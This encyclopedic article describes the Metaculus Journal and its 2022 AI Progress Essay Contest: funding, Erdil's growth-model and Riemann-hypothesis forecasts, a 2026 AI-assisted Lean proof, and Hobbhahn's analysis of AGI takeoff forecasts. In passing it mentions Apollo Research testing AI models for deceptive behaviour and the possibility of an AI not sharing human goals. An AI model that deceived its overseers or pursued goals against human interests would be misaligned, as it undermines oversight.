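# The Metaculus Journal and its forecast-backed essays on AI progress

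## What the Metaculus Journal was, who wrote for it and who paid

The Metaculus Journal was the essay outlet of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. It was most active in 2021 and 2022. Its essays covered science, economics, public health and war, and each had to include numerical forecasts that could later be checked. Only a small share of its essays were about artificial intelligence until early 2022, when Metaculus held a contest that drew more than 20 essays on the future of AI. Enough time has passed to compare some of the contest essays' forecasts with what happened.

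### How Metaculus works

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded the site in November 2015, according to *Metaculus*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement of people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good). Users don't bet money on the questions. Each question states precisely what would count as a yes, or which number or date forecasters should estimate. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, a user gives a probability. On a question about timing, the user spreads probability across possible dates, and the median is the date before which half of that probability falls.

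Metaculus then combines the forecasts of all users who answered a question into the community prediction. In the Journal's years the site also calculated the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. Once the outcome is known, Metaculus resolves the question (settles the answer) and scores everyone who forecast. Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, the guide for entrants to the AI contest, explains that a combined forecast usually beats a single one because each forecaster holds only part of the relevant information and individual biases can cancel out. Biases don't cancel out if the group as a whole leans one way, as volunteers who chose to forecast AI might.

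### The Fortified Essay

Metaculus used the name Fortified Essay for an essay that contains numerical forecasts and argues from forecasting questions. Metaculus wanted these essays because a community prediction of 30% does not show what pushes the figure up or down, or what a health department or a foundation should do about it. Users sometimes explained their thinking in the comments under a question, which Metaculus considered valuable, but the scoring system rewarded only the forecast. An essay could explain the reasoning, work through the consequences, make recommendations, and help readers judge how much weight the forecast deserved.

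The format also put some pressure on writers to be specific, since attaching a probability to a claim leaves less room for "may" and "could". But the events that settle an essay's questions do not settle its argument, because a writer can forecast accurately for a bad reason or choose questions only loosely related to the thesis.

Metaculus advertised for writers on 6 October 2021. In the notice, which it later updated, it invited researchers, postdocs, data scientists and "rationality enthusiasts" to write on subjects they already knew well. Each essay had to be at least 1,000 words long and include at least two original forecasting questions, on which the author had to forecast publicly. Metaculus paid $300 per essay and $25 per question, with more for especially good pieces that could attract several thousand page views. An essay with two questions therefore earned $350, and a writer who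 filled the monthly quota of five earned $1,750. The fee was reasonable for writing up existing knowledge but low for new research, which may be why Metaculus looked for people who already had expertise.

The same notice gave applicants four published examples. The economist Arnold Kling had compared competing theories of inflation, the physical chemist Kevin Ausman had written about the future of nanotechnology, and the geopolitical analyst Adam Ragozzino had written about the spread of the Islamic State in Nigeria. Ege Erdil, who later won two of the AI contest's prizes, had written about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers.

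The audio edition covers a similarly wide range of subjects. Metaculus released 20 readings between 10 April and 2 October 2022. Jon Servello, a public health researcher, wrote about the first malaria vaccine to reach wide use. Robert de Neufville, a "superforecaster" (a label for people with unusually good forecasting records), wrote twice on how the war in Ukraine might end. The space systems engineer Kostas Konstantinidis wrote about orbital debris and the chances of life on icy moons, and Ryan Beck wrote about the growth of wind and solar power. Other readings dealt with housing rules, weight-loss drugs, embryo selection and the deadliest population crashes in history. Only one of the 20 is plainly about AI, an essay on attempts to make AI systems explain their decisions and on whether explanations would make people trust them. Jacob Falkovich's essay on perception in brains and computers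 comes close. Metaculus described the Journal as covering "science, mathematics, technology, policy, and politics".

### The AI Progress Essay Contest

Metaculus had already run a contest of this kind, the *Szilard Fortified Essay Contest* (2021), which offered $1,000 for essays on nuclear risk between November 2021 and 1 February 2022. Its judges were Peter Scoblic of the Harvard Kennedy School, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, and Michael Aird of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

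The contest on AI opened a week after that one closed and offered more than six times the money. It grew out of a large forecasting tournament, described in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), that ran from December 2020 to May 2023 and offered $50,000 in prizes. Of that, $43,500 went to the best forecasters on three rounds of about 30 questions each, on short-term, medium-term and long-term progress, and $6,500 was for essays.

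The tournament included questions that would resolve only after the prize money had gone out, so answers to them could not affect anyone's ranking. Metaculus nevertheless thought these questions might be the most important for understanding the future of AI. Judges could reward a good argument about 2040 in 2023, when no scoring rule could yet reward a correct forecast, and Metaculus planned from the start for the prize essays to draw on these long-range forecasts.

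The essay award was named after Hubert Dreyfus, the American philosopher, whom Metaculus praised for "incisive and prescient analyses of the prospects and limits of AI". Dreyfus was best known as a critic of the field, so he was a slightly odd choice for a contest mainly about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Metaculus accepted entries from 8 February to 16 April 2022 and offered five prizes, of $2,250, $1,750, $1,250, $750 and $500. It hoped for essays of 700 to 2,000 words and allowed up to 3,000, plus 500 for notes and references. Every entry had to include at least three forecasts from a list of existing Metaculus questions. Commissioned writers for the Journal had to invent their questions, whereas contestants had to make sense of forecasts the crowd had already made, so several of the winning essays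 are as much about Metaculus as about AI.

Two thirds of the mark depended on quality and one third on relevance to the medium-term and long-term future of AI. The quality criteria were originality, a grasp of both forecasting and machine learning, clear writing, and the ability to combine the tournament's predictions into a coherent picture. Metaculus wanted entries written at a level between *Scientific American* and a review article in *Science* or *Nature*. Entries were not marked on accuracy, which could not have been judged in time for forecasts reaching years ahead. Once moderators had accepted an entry, it appeared on the site without its author's name, and Metaculus encouraged entrants to respond to one another.

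The organisers also suggested topics in their launch notice, *Metaculus launches contest for essays with quantitative predictions about AI*, on the discussion site LessWrong. These included whether more computing power would be enough to reach human-level performance in areas such as language and vision, and when automation by AI would contribute more than 5%, 25%, 50% or 95% of US economic output. The organisers also suggested writing forecasts that could be proved wrong, based on the disagreements in a set of long conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had held in late 2021.

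The judges are harder to identify than those of the nuclear contest. The contest page showed three portraits without names, and the image files give only the first names Jack, Owain and Tamay. Owain is very probably Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, who sat on the tournament's advisory board. The surnames of the other two are unconfirmed.

Metaculus received more than 20 entries and chose five winning essays by four authors. Erdil won with two essays on economic growth, although the prize's first announcement, in 2020, had limited each participant to one entry. The other winners were Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote on how abruptly advanced AI might arrive, and the Metaculus users AABoyles and steven0461, who wrote on past surprises in AI and on futures in which transformative AI comes late. Hobbhahn later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models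 for deceptive behaviour. Erdil worked at the research group Epoch AI and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents.

### Who paid

None of Metaculus's known grants was for the Journal. Metaculus's largest backer by far is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which lists five awards to Metaculus totaling just under $11.9 million.

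Open Philanthropy awarded the first, a $100,000 contract for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, in 2019 on the recommendation of Carl Shulman, an outside investigator. Three much larger grants for the forecasting platform followed. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022), a record kept by the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, reports a grant of $5.5 million in May 2022 for the platform and its services. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* (2023) records another $3 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) records $2.75 million a year later. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* reports the fifth award, $532,400 for tournaments that pit language models against human forecasters.

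The grant of May 2022 came after the AI contest had closed. The annual letter by Metaculus's chief executive, Gaia Dempsey, in *Metaculus Year in Review 2022* makes it fairly clear that the company used the grant to double its staff and build teams for leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design. Dempsey does not mention an editorial team.

Only one source mentions funding specifically for Fortified Essays. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports two grants made to Metaculus in 2021 by the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects useful to the effective altruism movement. The first was $234,543 for staff salaries, to support about ten tournaments and an annual survey of the site's impact. The second was $73,500, mostly to employ a writer of forecasting questions for a year, and included $20,000 for prizes to be shared between forecasting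 tournaments and "fortified essay" competitions. Aird, who soon became a judge of the nuclear contest, gathered the information on both grants but did not vote on them, because he was already working with Metaculus on a tournament.

So even this $20,000 was for competitions rather than commissioned essays, and only part of it was for essay contests. The $6,500 for the AI contest may have come from another source, since Metaculus had promised that sum in December 2020, before either grant. Daniel and colleagues describe the parent tournament as a project with Open Philanthropy, so the prize money could plausibly have come from the 2019 contract, though no published account confirms this.

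The Journal writers' fees probably came from the general budget and would have been a small part of it. Dempsey counted 40 Journal essays in 2022. At the advertised minimum of $350 each, they would have cost $14,000 before bonuses and editing, about 0.25% of the grant Open Philanthropy made that May.

### What became of the Journal

The Journal peaked in 2022. Besides the 40 essays and the contest, Metaculus launched the podcast of audio readings, which stopped in October. It also republished some Journal pieces on the EA Forum, including essays on US-China nuclear risk and embryo selection.

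In July 2023 the Journal returned with a series about forecasting itself. Metaculus' *Introducing 'Shared Vision'* presents the series as advice from professional forecasters. De Neufville wrote on how to forecast extraordinary events. Jared Leibowitch explained how writing fiction can improve a forecast, using the question of legal rights for AIs as the example. Beck, by then on the Metaculus staff, asked when a forecaster should depart from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. The Journal had begun by hiring a chemist to write about nanotechnology and an economist to write about inflation, but these three authors were forecasters writing for other forecasters.

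From then on the company mainly published news, such as tournament launches, new features and lists of winners. The EA Forum entry collects these posts up to February 2026, and none announces that the Journal has closed. Metaculus still publishes longer pieces, mostly reports on its own competitions. One of these (Metaculus, 2026) analyses a tournament from early that year in which 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 scored questions and Metaculus compared the best bots with professional human forecasters.

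Metaculus' main funder, Coefficient Giving, has moved away from funding forecasting as a field of its own. On 25 February 2026, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which has been inactive since 30 March. It still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes, including the one for transformative AI.

The Journal now exists only as an archive on Metaculus's site, which hosts the contest's rules and results. The essays are there too, as "notebooks", the site's term for pages of text that users write in its editor.

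## Essays that forecast from growth models and base rates

Some of the Journal's forecasts came from a formula, either a model of economic growth or a count of how often similar things had happened before. Ege Erdil used formulas in both of his prize-winning contest essays and in an earlier piece about the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The prize essays deal with changes in the world economy that have not happened yet, but a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about 30 years before the earlier of Erdil's two median dates.

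### How fast growth would accelerate after AGI

Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff*, which Metaculus published in 2022, is about takeoff, the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI far beyond human ability. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. None has ever existed, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Erdil thought they could still say something about takeoff, because AGI would be much easier to improve than people are. For example, a billion dollars can buy a great deal of extra speed for an AI system but can't make a mathematician's brain run twice as fast.

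The essay applies to AI a model that others had used for the long-run growth of the world economy:

dx/dt = r·x^(1+B)

Here x is the yearly output of AI systems, measured so that x = 1 equals today's gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year). The left side, dx/dt, is the speed at which that output grows. The number r sets the pace, and B sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. If B were 0, each doubling would take as long as the last, which is ordinary exponential growth. With B above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and x becomes infinite at a definite date, which Erdil calls the singularity. The wait from a starting value x(0) is

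x(0)^(−B) / (B·r)

No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must stop working by this date at the latest. Growth would be extremely fast for some time before then.

Economists have a reason to expect growth of this kind. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) explained that for most of the past 10,000 years higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, which raised output further, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and rising output stopped producing more workers. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson concluded that sufficiently rapid automation could restart the acceleration.

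Erdil took B ≈ 0.5 from the economist David Roodman, who had fitted a version of the model with random variation to historical GWP. B has no units, so it would stay the same if history had run a thousand times faster, although r would change. Erdil therefore thought that the same B might hold for AI. As a rough check, he noted that if the economy of the year 1 CE grew by 0.1% a year, the singularity should come 1,000/B years later, which is within 1,000 years if B is above 1. But the same arithmetic with B = 0.5 gives a date of about 2001, which has also passed. Random variation can explain a miss of a few decades, though the long stretch of steady growth that Davidson describes also fits the model poorly.

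Erdil estimated r from AI industry figures. He assumed that before AGI, growth in AI output depends on f, the resources people put into improving AI, so that dx/dt = r·f^(1+B). He put AI revenue at $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment in 2021 at about $100 billion. Measured against a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, the yearly rise in revenue was 0.0001 and investment, f, was 0.001. With 1+B at 1.5, f^(1+B) is about 0.00003, and dividing 0.0001 by that gives r ≈ 3. Roodman's fit to human history corresponds to an r of about 0.05, so on this estimate AI improves about 60 times as fast as civilisation has.

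Erdil then supposed that AGI arrived immediately and that the world spent its entire output on improving it, which makes x(0) = 1. The wait would be 1/(0.5 × 3) years, or 8 months. World output would double in about 70 days, then again in about 50. With Roodman's r, the wait would be 40 years.

The world could not spend everything on AI, because trying to would drive up the price of chips and everything else AI needs. Erdil thought the practical limit was 10% to 20% of GWP. At that share, the 8-month figure would apply only after the economy had doubled two or three times, which he expected to happen between 2060 and 2080.

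He next gave each input a range and drew random samples. The median result was three months, with a quarter of the results under about one month and a quarter over about one year. Metaculus reported only the median in its announcement of the winners. The median depends heavily on how large the world economy is when AGI arrives. Erdil's middle estimate was about 90 times today's size, or six to seven doublings, which would take about 130 years at the present rate of one doubling every 20 years. When he substituted the Metaculus community's much earlier dates for AGI, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile rose to four months, one year and three years. If AGI arrived in an economy of today's size and received 7% of GWP, his middle estimate for that share, the formula would give about two and a half years. Erdil pointed out that a later AGI implies a faster takeoff. The three-month median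 is therefore not a suitable estimate for anyone who expects AGI soon.

The estimate of r is the shakiest part, because it comes from one year's change in a rough revenue figure. Erdil's sources included an estimate that AI investment rose from $36 billion in 2020 to $77.5 billion in 2021. If the 2020 money produced the growth in revenue, r is about 15 and the wait falls from 8 months to seven weeks. The choice of B matters about as much, because r is calculated from it. Using B = 0.4 throughout lowers r to 1.6 and lengthens the wait to 19 months, while B = 0.6 raises r to 6.3 and shortens the wait to about three months. These recalculations are not Erdil's. His range for r includes most of these values, but he sampled r and B independently.

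A sudden switch from no AGI to AGI is also unlikely, so Erdil added a version in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI:

dx/dt = r·(f + x)^(ρ(1+B))·f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

The new symbol, ρ, runs from 0, when only human effort counts, to about 1, when AI can replace people entirely. Growth starts to accelerate by itself once ρ passes 1/(1+B), which is two thirds if B is 0.5. Erdil had no data on how quickly ρ was rising, so he tried various paths based on different views of when AGI would arrive. In most of them, AGI became visible a year or two in advance, and growth was 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity.

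Erdil closed with three forecasts. He gave 95% to AGI having a big effect on growth years before the singularity, 75% to GWP doubling within eight years before it ever doubles within two, and 50% to its doubling within four years before it doubles within one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed the last as a test for telling slow takeoff from fast, and it was the question most of Erdil's readers cared about. His 50% seems right given how much depended on a path for ρ that he had to make up. An eight-year doubling needs growth of about 9% a year and a four-year doubling about 19%. The world economy has stayed well below both rates, and all three forecasts remain open.

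In a later paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold and examined nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the pace of automation. *Hyperbolic takeoff* has no separate terms for any of these, although they would largely determine how fast ρ could rise.

### How long the present kind of growth might last

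Erdil's other prize essay, *Phase Transitions and AGI*, also on Metaculus, is about when growth might next speed up. It starts from a paper in which the economist Robin Hanson described economic history as a series of long phases, each with its own steady growth rate. World output doubled about every 100,000 years while people lived by foraging, about every 1,000 years under farming, and about every 10 years since industrialisation, though each figure could be out by a factor of two. Erdil put the current doubling time at about 20 years. The transitions were quick by the standards of their time. Farming became dominant over about 1,000 years, and industry over about 200.

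The phases differ enormously in length but contain similar numbers of doublings. Foraging had 8.9 and farming had 7.5, on Hanson's figures. The industrial phase has already had about 10. Erdil therefore counted time in doublings. He assumed that a phase has the same unknown chance of ending at each doubling, however many came before. He began with a standard "uninformative" prior, a starting assumption meant to favour no particular value for that chance, and updated it on the history so far.

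Erdil got his answer by simulation, but a short formula also gives it. The chance that the present phase lasts at least another d doublings is (26.4/(26.4 + d))², where 26.4 is the total number of doublings in all three phases to date. The median is about 11 more doublings, or some 220 years at the present pace. Metaculus rounded this to 10 doublings in its summary. The chance that the phase ends within two doublings is 14%. Erdil also made a cruder estimate, in which ten doublings without a change suggest a chance of about 10% per doubling, and so a median of about seven more. He also tried a distribution that allows for much longer phases, but preferred not to use it because it left room for thousands more doublings, which may be physically impossible.

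Erdil used a Bayes factor to show how much evidence would be needed to overturn the 14%. A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. A 14% chance means odds of about 1 to 6, so evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 would make a change within two doublings as likely as not. Erdil thought AI progress up to 2022 came "nowhere close" to that. Two doublings take about 40 years at his own rate, but Metaculus gave the period as about 20 years, perhaps because it used Hanson's faster doubling time. Under the formula, a change within 20 years, or one doubling, would need a Bayes factor of about 13 to be as likely as not.

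Erdil argued mainly against Bio Anchors, a forecasting method that compares the computing power needed to train AI with estimates based on the human brain and on evolution. It gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055. He agreed that the AI of 2022 looked as one would expect two to five doublings before a transition, but he thought such forecasts gave too little weight to how rarely transitions happen. If a transition did come within about a hundred years, he gave a 65% chance that AI would cause it. He left room for other causes because nobody in 1400 could have picked out industry as the next source of growth.

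The warning about rarity is useful, but the prior behind it is based on only two completed phases. Direct evidence about AI should outweigh such a prior fairly easily, and the required Bayes factor of 6 is modest. A positive result from a medical test provides evidence that strong if the test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 15% of healthy people. The history is also uncertain. The foraging phase may have been ten times shorter than Hanson's figures imply, and the move from farming to industry may have been part of a continuous acceleration.

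Together, the prize essays describe a long wait followed by a very short takeoff. *Hyperbolic takeoff* assumes six to seven doublings before AGI, close to the seven in the cruder estimate here, so Erdil was consistent about dates. He was less consistent about history, because Roodman's curve accelerates continuously, while each of Hanson's phases grows at a steady rate until a faster one replaces it. If Hanson is right, B = 0.5 may only be an artifact of fitting one smooth curve to two jumps, and AGI might bring a faster but steady phase with no singularity.

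Erdil has since become more willing to argue from the brain, a kind of comparison he considered too uncertain in 2022 to move him far from the historical base rate. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he took the brain as proof that human-level ability is possible with computing power that AI companies already had, if they could find the right algorithm. He assumed that finding it would take between the amount of computing used so far and 10^45 operations, an upper limit for all of evolution, and that each tenfold increase in that range was equally likely to be enough. A thousandfold increase by the end of the decade would cover about 20% of the range. Erdil halved this to allow for doubts about the model, which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thought the true figure was probably well above that.

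### The Riemann hypothesis

Erdil's 2021 essay for the Journal, *Riemann Hypothesis*, gave a 90% chance that the hypothesis was true, the same as the Metaculus community. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. The places where the function equals zero determine how the prime numbers deviate from their average spacing. Bernhard Riemann guessed that all the zeros, except those at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is as small as it can be. Erdil saw no particular reason to expect an answer soon, because existing methods seemed unable to reach the region where the zeros lie.

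To forecast the date, he used Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has rarely or never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it occurs on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an event that has not occurred over a long period, this is roughly one divided by the length of the period.

Erdil gave more weight to the later years of the 162 since 1859, because more mathematicians with better tools were working on the problem. He assumed that effort grew by 2% a year, which makes the total effort up to 2021 about 50 times the effort of 2021 alone. The rule then gives a chance of about 1 in 50 per year and a median wait of 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, which puts the median date in 2056.

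His other estimate used the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. One of them, the Poincaré conjecture, was solved during the 21 years he counted. The rule gives (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2), or 1.34% per problem per year, and a median of 2073. Erdil started the count in 2000 because the institute chose problems that were still unsolved then, so including earlier years would have biased the rate downwards. The community's median was 2067, between his two estimates.

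The effort model is sensitive to its growth rate. Erdil ignored growth after 2021 because he thought it small compared with the yearly chance of a solution, but both are 2%. The table adds two variants he did not calculate and the chance of a resolution within five years under each model.

| Assumption | Median date | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Effort constant since 1859 (added here) | 2133 | 3% |
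| Effort grew 2% a year until 2021, then stayed level (Erdil) | 2056 | 9.5% |
| Effort keeps growing 2% a year after 2021 (added here) | 2047 | 10% |
| Base rate of the Millennium Prize Problems (Erdil) | 2073 | 6.5% |

Effort may not have grown at all. Before the proof, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying "nothing is happening". Number theorists cared about the problem but had no idea where to start, so they worked on others. At a workshop in October 2024, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet".

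On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had discovered with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) reported that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors. Sutherland also ran checks with Claude's help and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

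Erdil was right that the hypothesis was probably true, but his forecast date was far too late. His models gave a proof within five years only a 6% to 10% chance, so the proof counts against them but doesn't refute them, since events that unlikely should happen now and then. Anyone who had given even odds to a resolution by 2026 would gain a Bayes factor of about 5 over the effort model and nearly 8 over the Millennium base rate.

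The base rate looks worse when a second problem is counted. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). At 1.34% a year each, the chance that two or more of the six open problems would be solved within five years was about 5%, and the chance that two would be solved within three months of each other was well under 1%. These figures assume that the problems are independent, which is unreasonable if a new method works on several of them.

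Neither of Erdil's models had a term for AI doing the mathematics. The effort model could have included one, since AI can increase the work that goes into a problem much faster than 2% a year. Human guidance still mattered. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarised a report that Alpöge had spent months directing Claude. Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result. In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, only months after the Riemann essay, Erdil considered AI that speeds up research, but he applied the idea to research on AI itself.

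When he wrote, Metaculus already had a question on this possibility, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which the user isinlor (2020) had posted in August 2020. By November 2025 the community gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next problem, yet its median date for settling the Riemann hypothesis was still December 2059.

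## Essays that interpret crowd forecasts on takeoff, delay and regulation

Several contest entrants tried to work out what the crowd's forecasts implied when taken together. Marius Hobbhahn did this for takeoff in *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, which Metaculus published in 2022. He found forecasts that seemed to contradict each other, though the contradiction is weaker than he thought.

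### Hobbhahn's evidence on takeoff

Early writers on AI safety often imagined a system that would improve itself exponentially. By 2022, some people expected AI to improve gradually instead. Hobbhahn thought the difference mattered for safety, because it is harder to persuade people that AI is dangerous when each system is only slightly better than the last.

Hobbhahn considered four ways to recognise a fast takeoff. The first three were a sharp rise in economic growth, a sharp rise in automation, or a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, each within a year of transformative AI. The first test is circular if transformative AI is defined by its effect on growth, as some people define it, and narrow AI systems might pass the other two. He used the fourth, the time between AGI and superintelligence, and called a takeoff fast if this was less than two years, a cut-off he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.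 He treated economic and scientific forecasts as indirect evidence.

Metaculus had two questions on the arrival of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier tests. The harder tests are in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). They include robotics and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose the AI as a machine, and Longterm Wiki reproduces them. When Hobbhahn wrote, the median dates were 2042 for the easier question and 2057 for the harder one. He took the 15-year gap as soft evidence for a slow takeoff, since in a fast one AI should pass the harder tests much sooner after the easier ones.

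Forecasters also answered two questions about how many months would pass between the easier AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at basically every task. The median forecasts were 13.5 and 7.15 months, which put superintelligence before the harder AGI. Hobbhahn saw this as logically inconsistent, like predicting that a human would reach Mars before the stratosphere, because a superintelligence should also pass the tests for the harder AGI.

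The economic forecasts implied much slower change. The median dates for world growth to average 6% and 10% a year over a decade were 2081 and 2131. The median was 2098 for the first year in which gross world product would exceed that of every earlier year by 30%, and 2224 for large-scale automation. The crowd didn't expect an AI to win a Nobel Prize until 2192, but Hobbhahn gave this figure less weight because the prizes are few, lag behind the science and follow old rules. In 2024, for example, half of the chemistry prize went to two of the people behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, rather than to the system itself.

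One economic question did mention AI, and the crowd gave a 70% chance that the world economy would grow by 30% in at least one of the 15 years after transformative AI. Hobbhahn would have expected a figure close to 100% from people who believed in a fast takeoff. He also saw other possible explanations for the lower figure, such as an AI that did not share human goals and so produced no growth, or growth that held steady at 20% a year.

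The 70% also explains much of why the growth date is as late as 2098, though Hobbhahn did not say so. If only transformative AI can produce a year of 30% growth, the chance of such a year by any given date is at most about 70% of the chance that the AI has arrived. It can't reach 50% until the chance of arrival reaches 71%, which may be decades after the median arrival date. An arrival date of 2057 and a growth date of 2098 are therefore fairly consistent. The 33 years between the first 30% year and the first decade of 10% growth are harder to explain, because three years at 30% and seven at 3% already average more than 10%.

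Hobbhahn also cited a forecast of 68%, apparently the chance that AGI would be built with deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. Progress in deep learning had come mostly from more data, bigger models and more computing power, so he expected shortages of these to slow a takeoff. He was less sure of a second argument, that systems which learn from their errors may have to wait for real-world feedback.

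He read most of the forecasts as mild evidence against a fast takeoff, but stressed that small changes in wording had produced completely different answers. To explain this, he suggested that people may reason from how AI works when asked about takeoff, and from history when asked about growth. Different people may also have answered the two kinds of question, or each person's forecasts may be consistent even though the combined forecasts are not.

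### Why the medians can be compatible

Hobbhahn's inconsistency depends on subtracting one median from another, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Suppose the future could go in only five ways, all equally likely.

| Easier AGI | Years until harder AGI | Harder AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 27 | 2057 |
| 2036 | 30 | 2066 |
| 2042 | 1 | 2043 |
| 2050 | 1 | 2051 |
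| 2060 | 1 | 2061 |

The medians of the first and last columns are 2042 and 2057, the same as on Metaculus. The median gap is one year, so in most cases superintelligence follows the easier AGI within 13.5 months.

In this example the early arrivals have the long gaps, and that pattern would need an explanation. An AI that passed the easier tests in 2030 might have done so with little general ability and no skill at robotics, while one that arrived in 2050 could draw on 20 more years of work on robots. Erdil's takeoff model also makes later takeoffs faster, because the economy is larger, but the effect is far too small to explain the pattern. At his growth rate the economy would expand by about 23% between 2036 and 2042, which would shorten the wait by about 10%, whereas in the example the wait falls from 30 years to one.

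The same medians can also arise without this pattern. If each of the five arrival dates has a 60% chance of a one-year gap and a 40% chance of a 27-year gap, the medians are again 2042, one year and 2057, but early arrivals are no more likely than late ones to have long gaps. The forecasts in Hobbhahn's essay are therefore compatible if the crowd saw a substantial chance that the harder AGI would take decades longer. In that case, the median of 13.5 months gives little indication of whether a fast takeoff is very likely.

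Later forecasts do have a long tail of this kind. In October 2025 the median time to superintelligence was 32.8 months, but the crowd gave a 25% chance that it would take more than 135 months, or about 11 years. That is well below a 40% chance of 27 years, and the 2022 forecast may have had a thinner tail, so part of the mismatch was probably real. Hobbhahn's suggestion that different people answered the questions is also plausible, since by October 2026 about 1,800 people had forecast the date of the easier AGI and only 357 had forecast the time from there to superintelligence.

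The shorter figure of 7.15 months may not belong in the comparison. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) concerns the wait for superintelligence of any kind. A companion question concerns a superintelligent "oracle", and Hobbhahn apparently used these two questions. An oracle is usually a system that only answers questions, so it could be superhuman at that and still fail the robotics test in the harder definition of AGI.

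### The same questions in 2026

The forecast dates moved soon after the contest. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a 2023 news report in The Decoder, reported that the median forecast for the harder version of AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The table compares Hobbhahn's figures with later ones.

| Source and date of reading | Easier AGI | Harder AGI | Months from easier AGI to superintelligence |
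|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, early 2022 | 2042 | 2057 | 13.5 |
| The Decoder, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | – |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32.8 |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | – |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 |
| Metaculus, early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

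The forecast date for the harder question moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025 and had returned to 2030 by late 2026.

Most of the mismatch that troubled Hobbhahn has disappeared. In October 2026 the two AGI dates were 38 months apart, down from 15 years. The forecast time to superintelligence had doubled to 28 months, just over his two-year limit, so the direct forecast now points to a slow takeoff by his definition.

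The crowd still expects the economy to change more gradually than AI itself. In the same October reading, the median Metaculus forecast for yearly world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4%. At that rate the economy would double in just under ten years, which is very fast by historical standards but far below 30%. The median came from only 35 forecasters.

In October 2026, the crowd put a quarter of its probability for the easier version of AGI on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters probably thought an existing system met the definition, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

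### Worlds without transformative AI

Hobbhahn's essay was about what happens once advanced AI arrives. The user steven0461 wrote about futures in which it does not, sketching a dozen scenarios without transformative AI by 2050 and estimating how likely each was. Metaculus listed the three that he considered most plausible:

- In "Hard AI" (21%), a transformative model needs much more computing power than the baseline forecast assumes.
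- In "Stabilized World" (16%), regulators and others coordinate to prevent or delay major investment in advanced AI.
- In "Ruined World" (14%), a catastrophe comes first.

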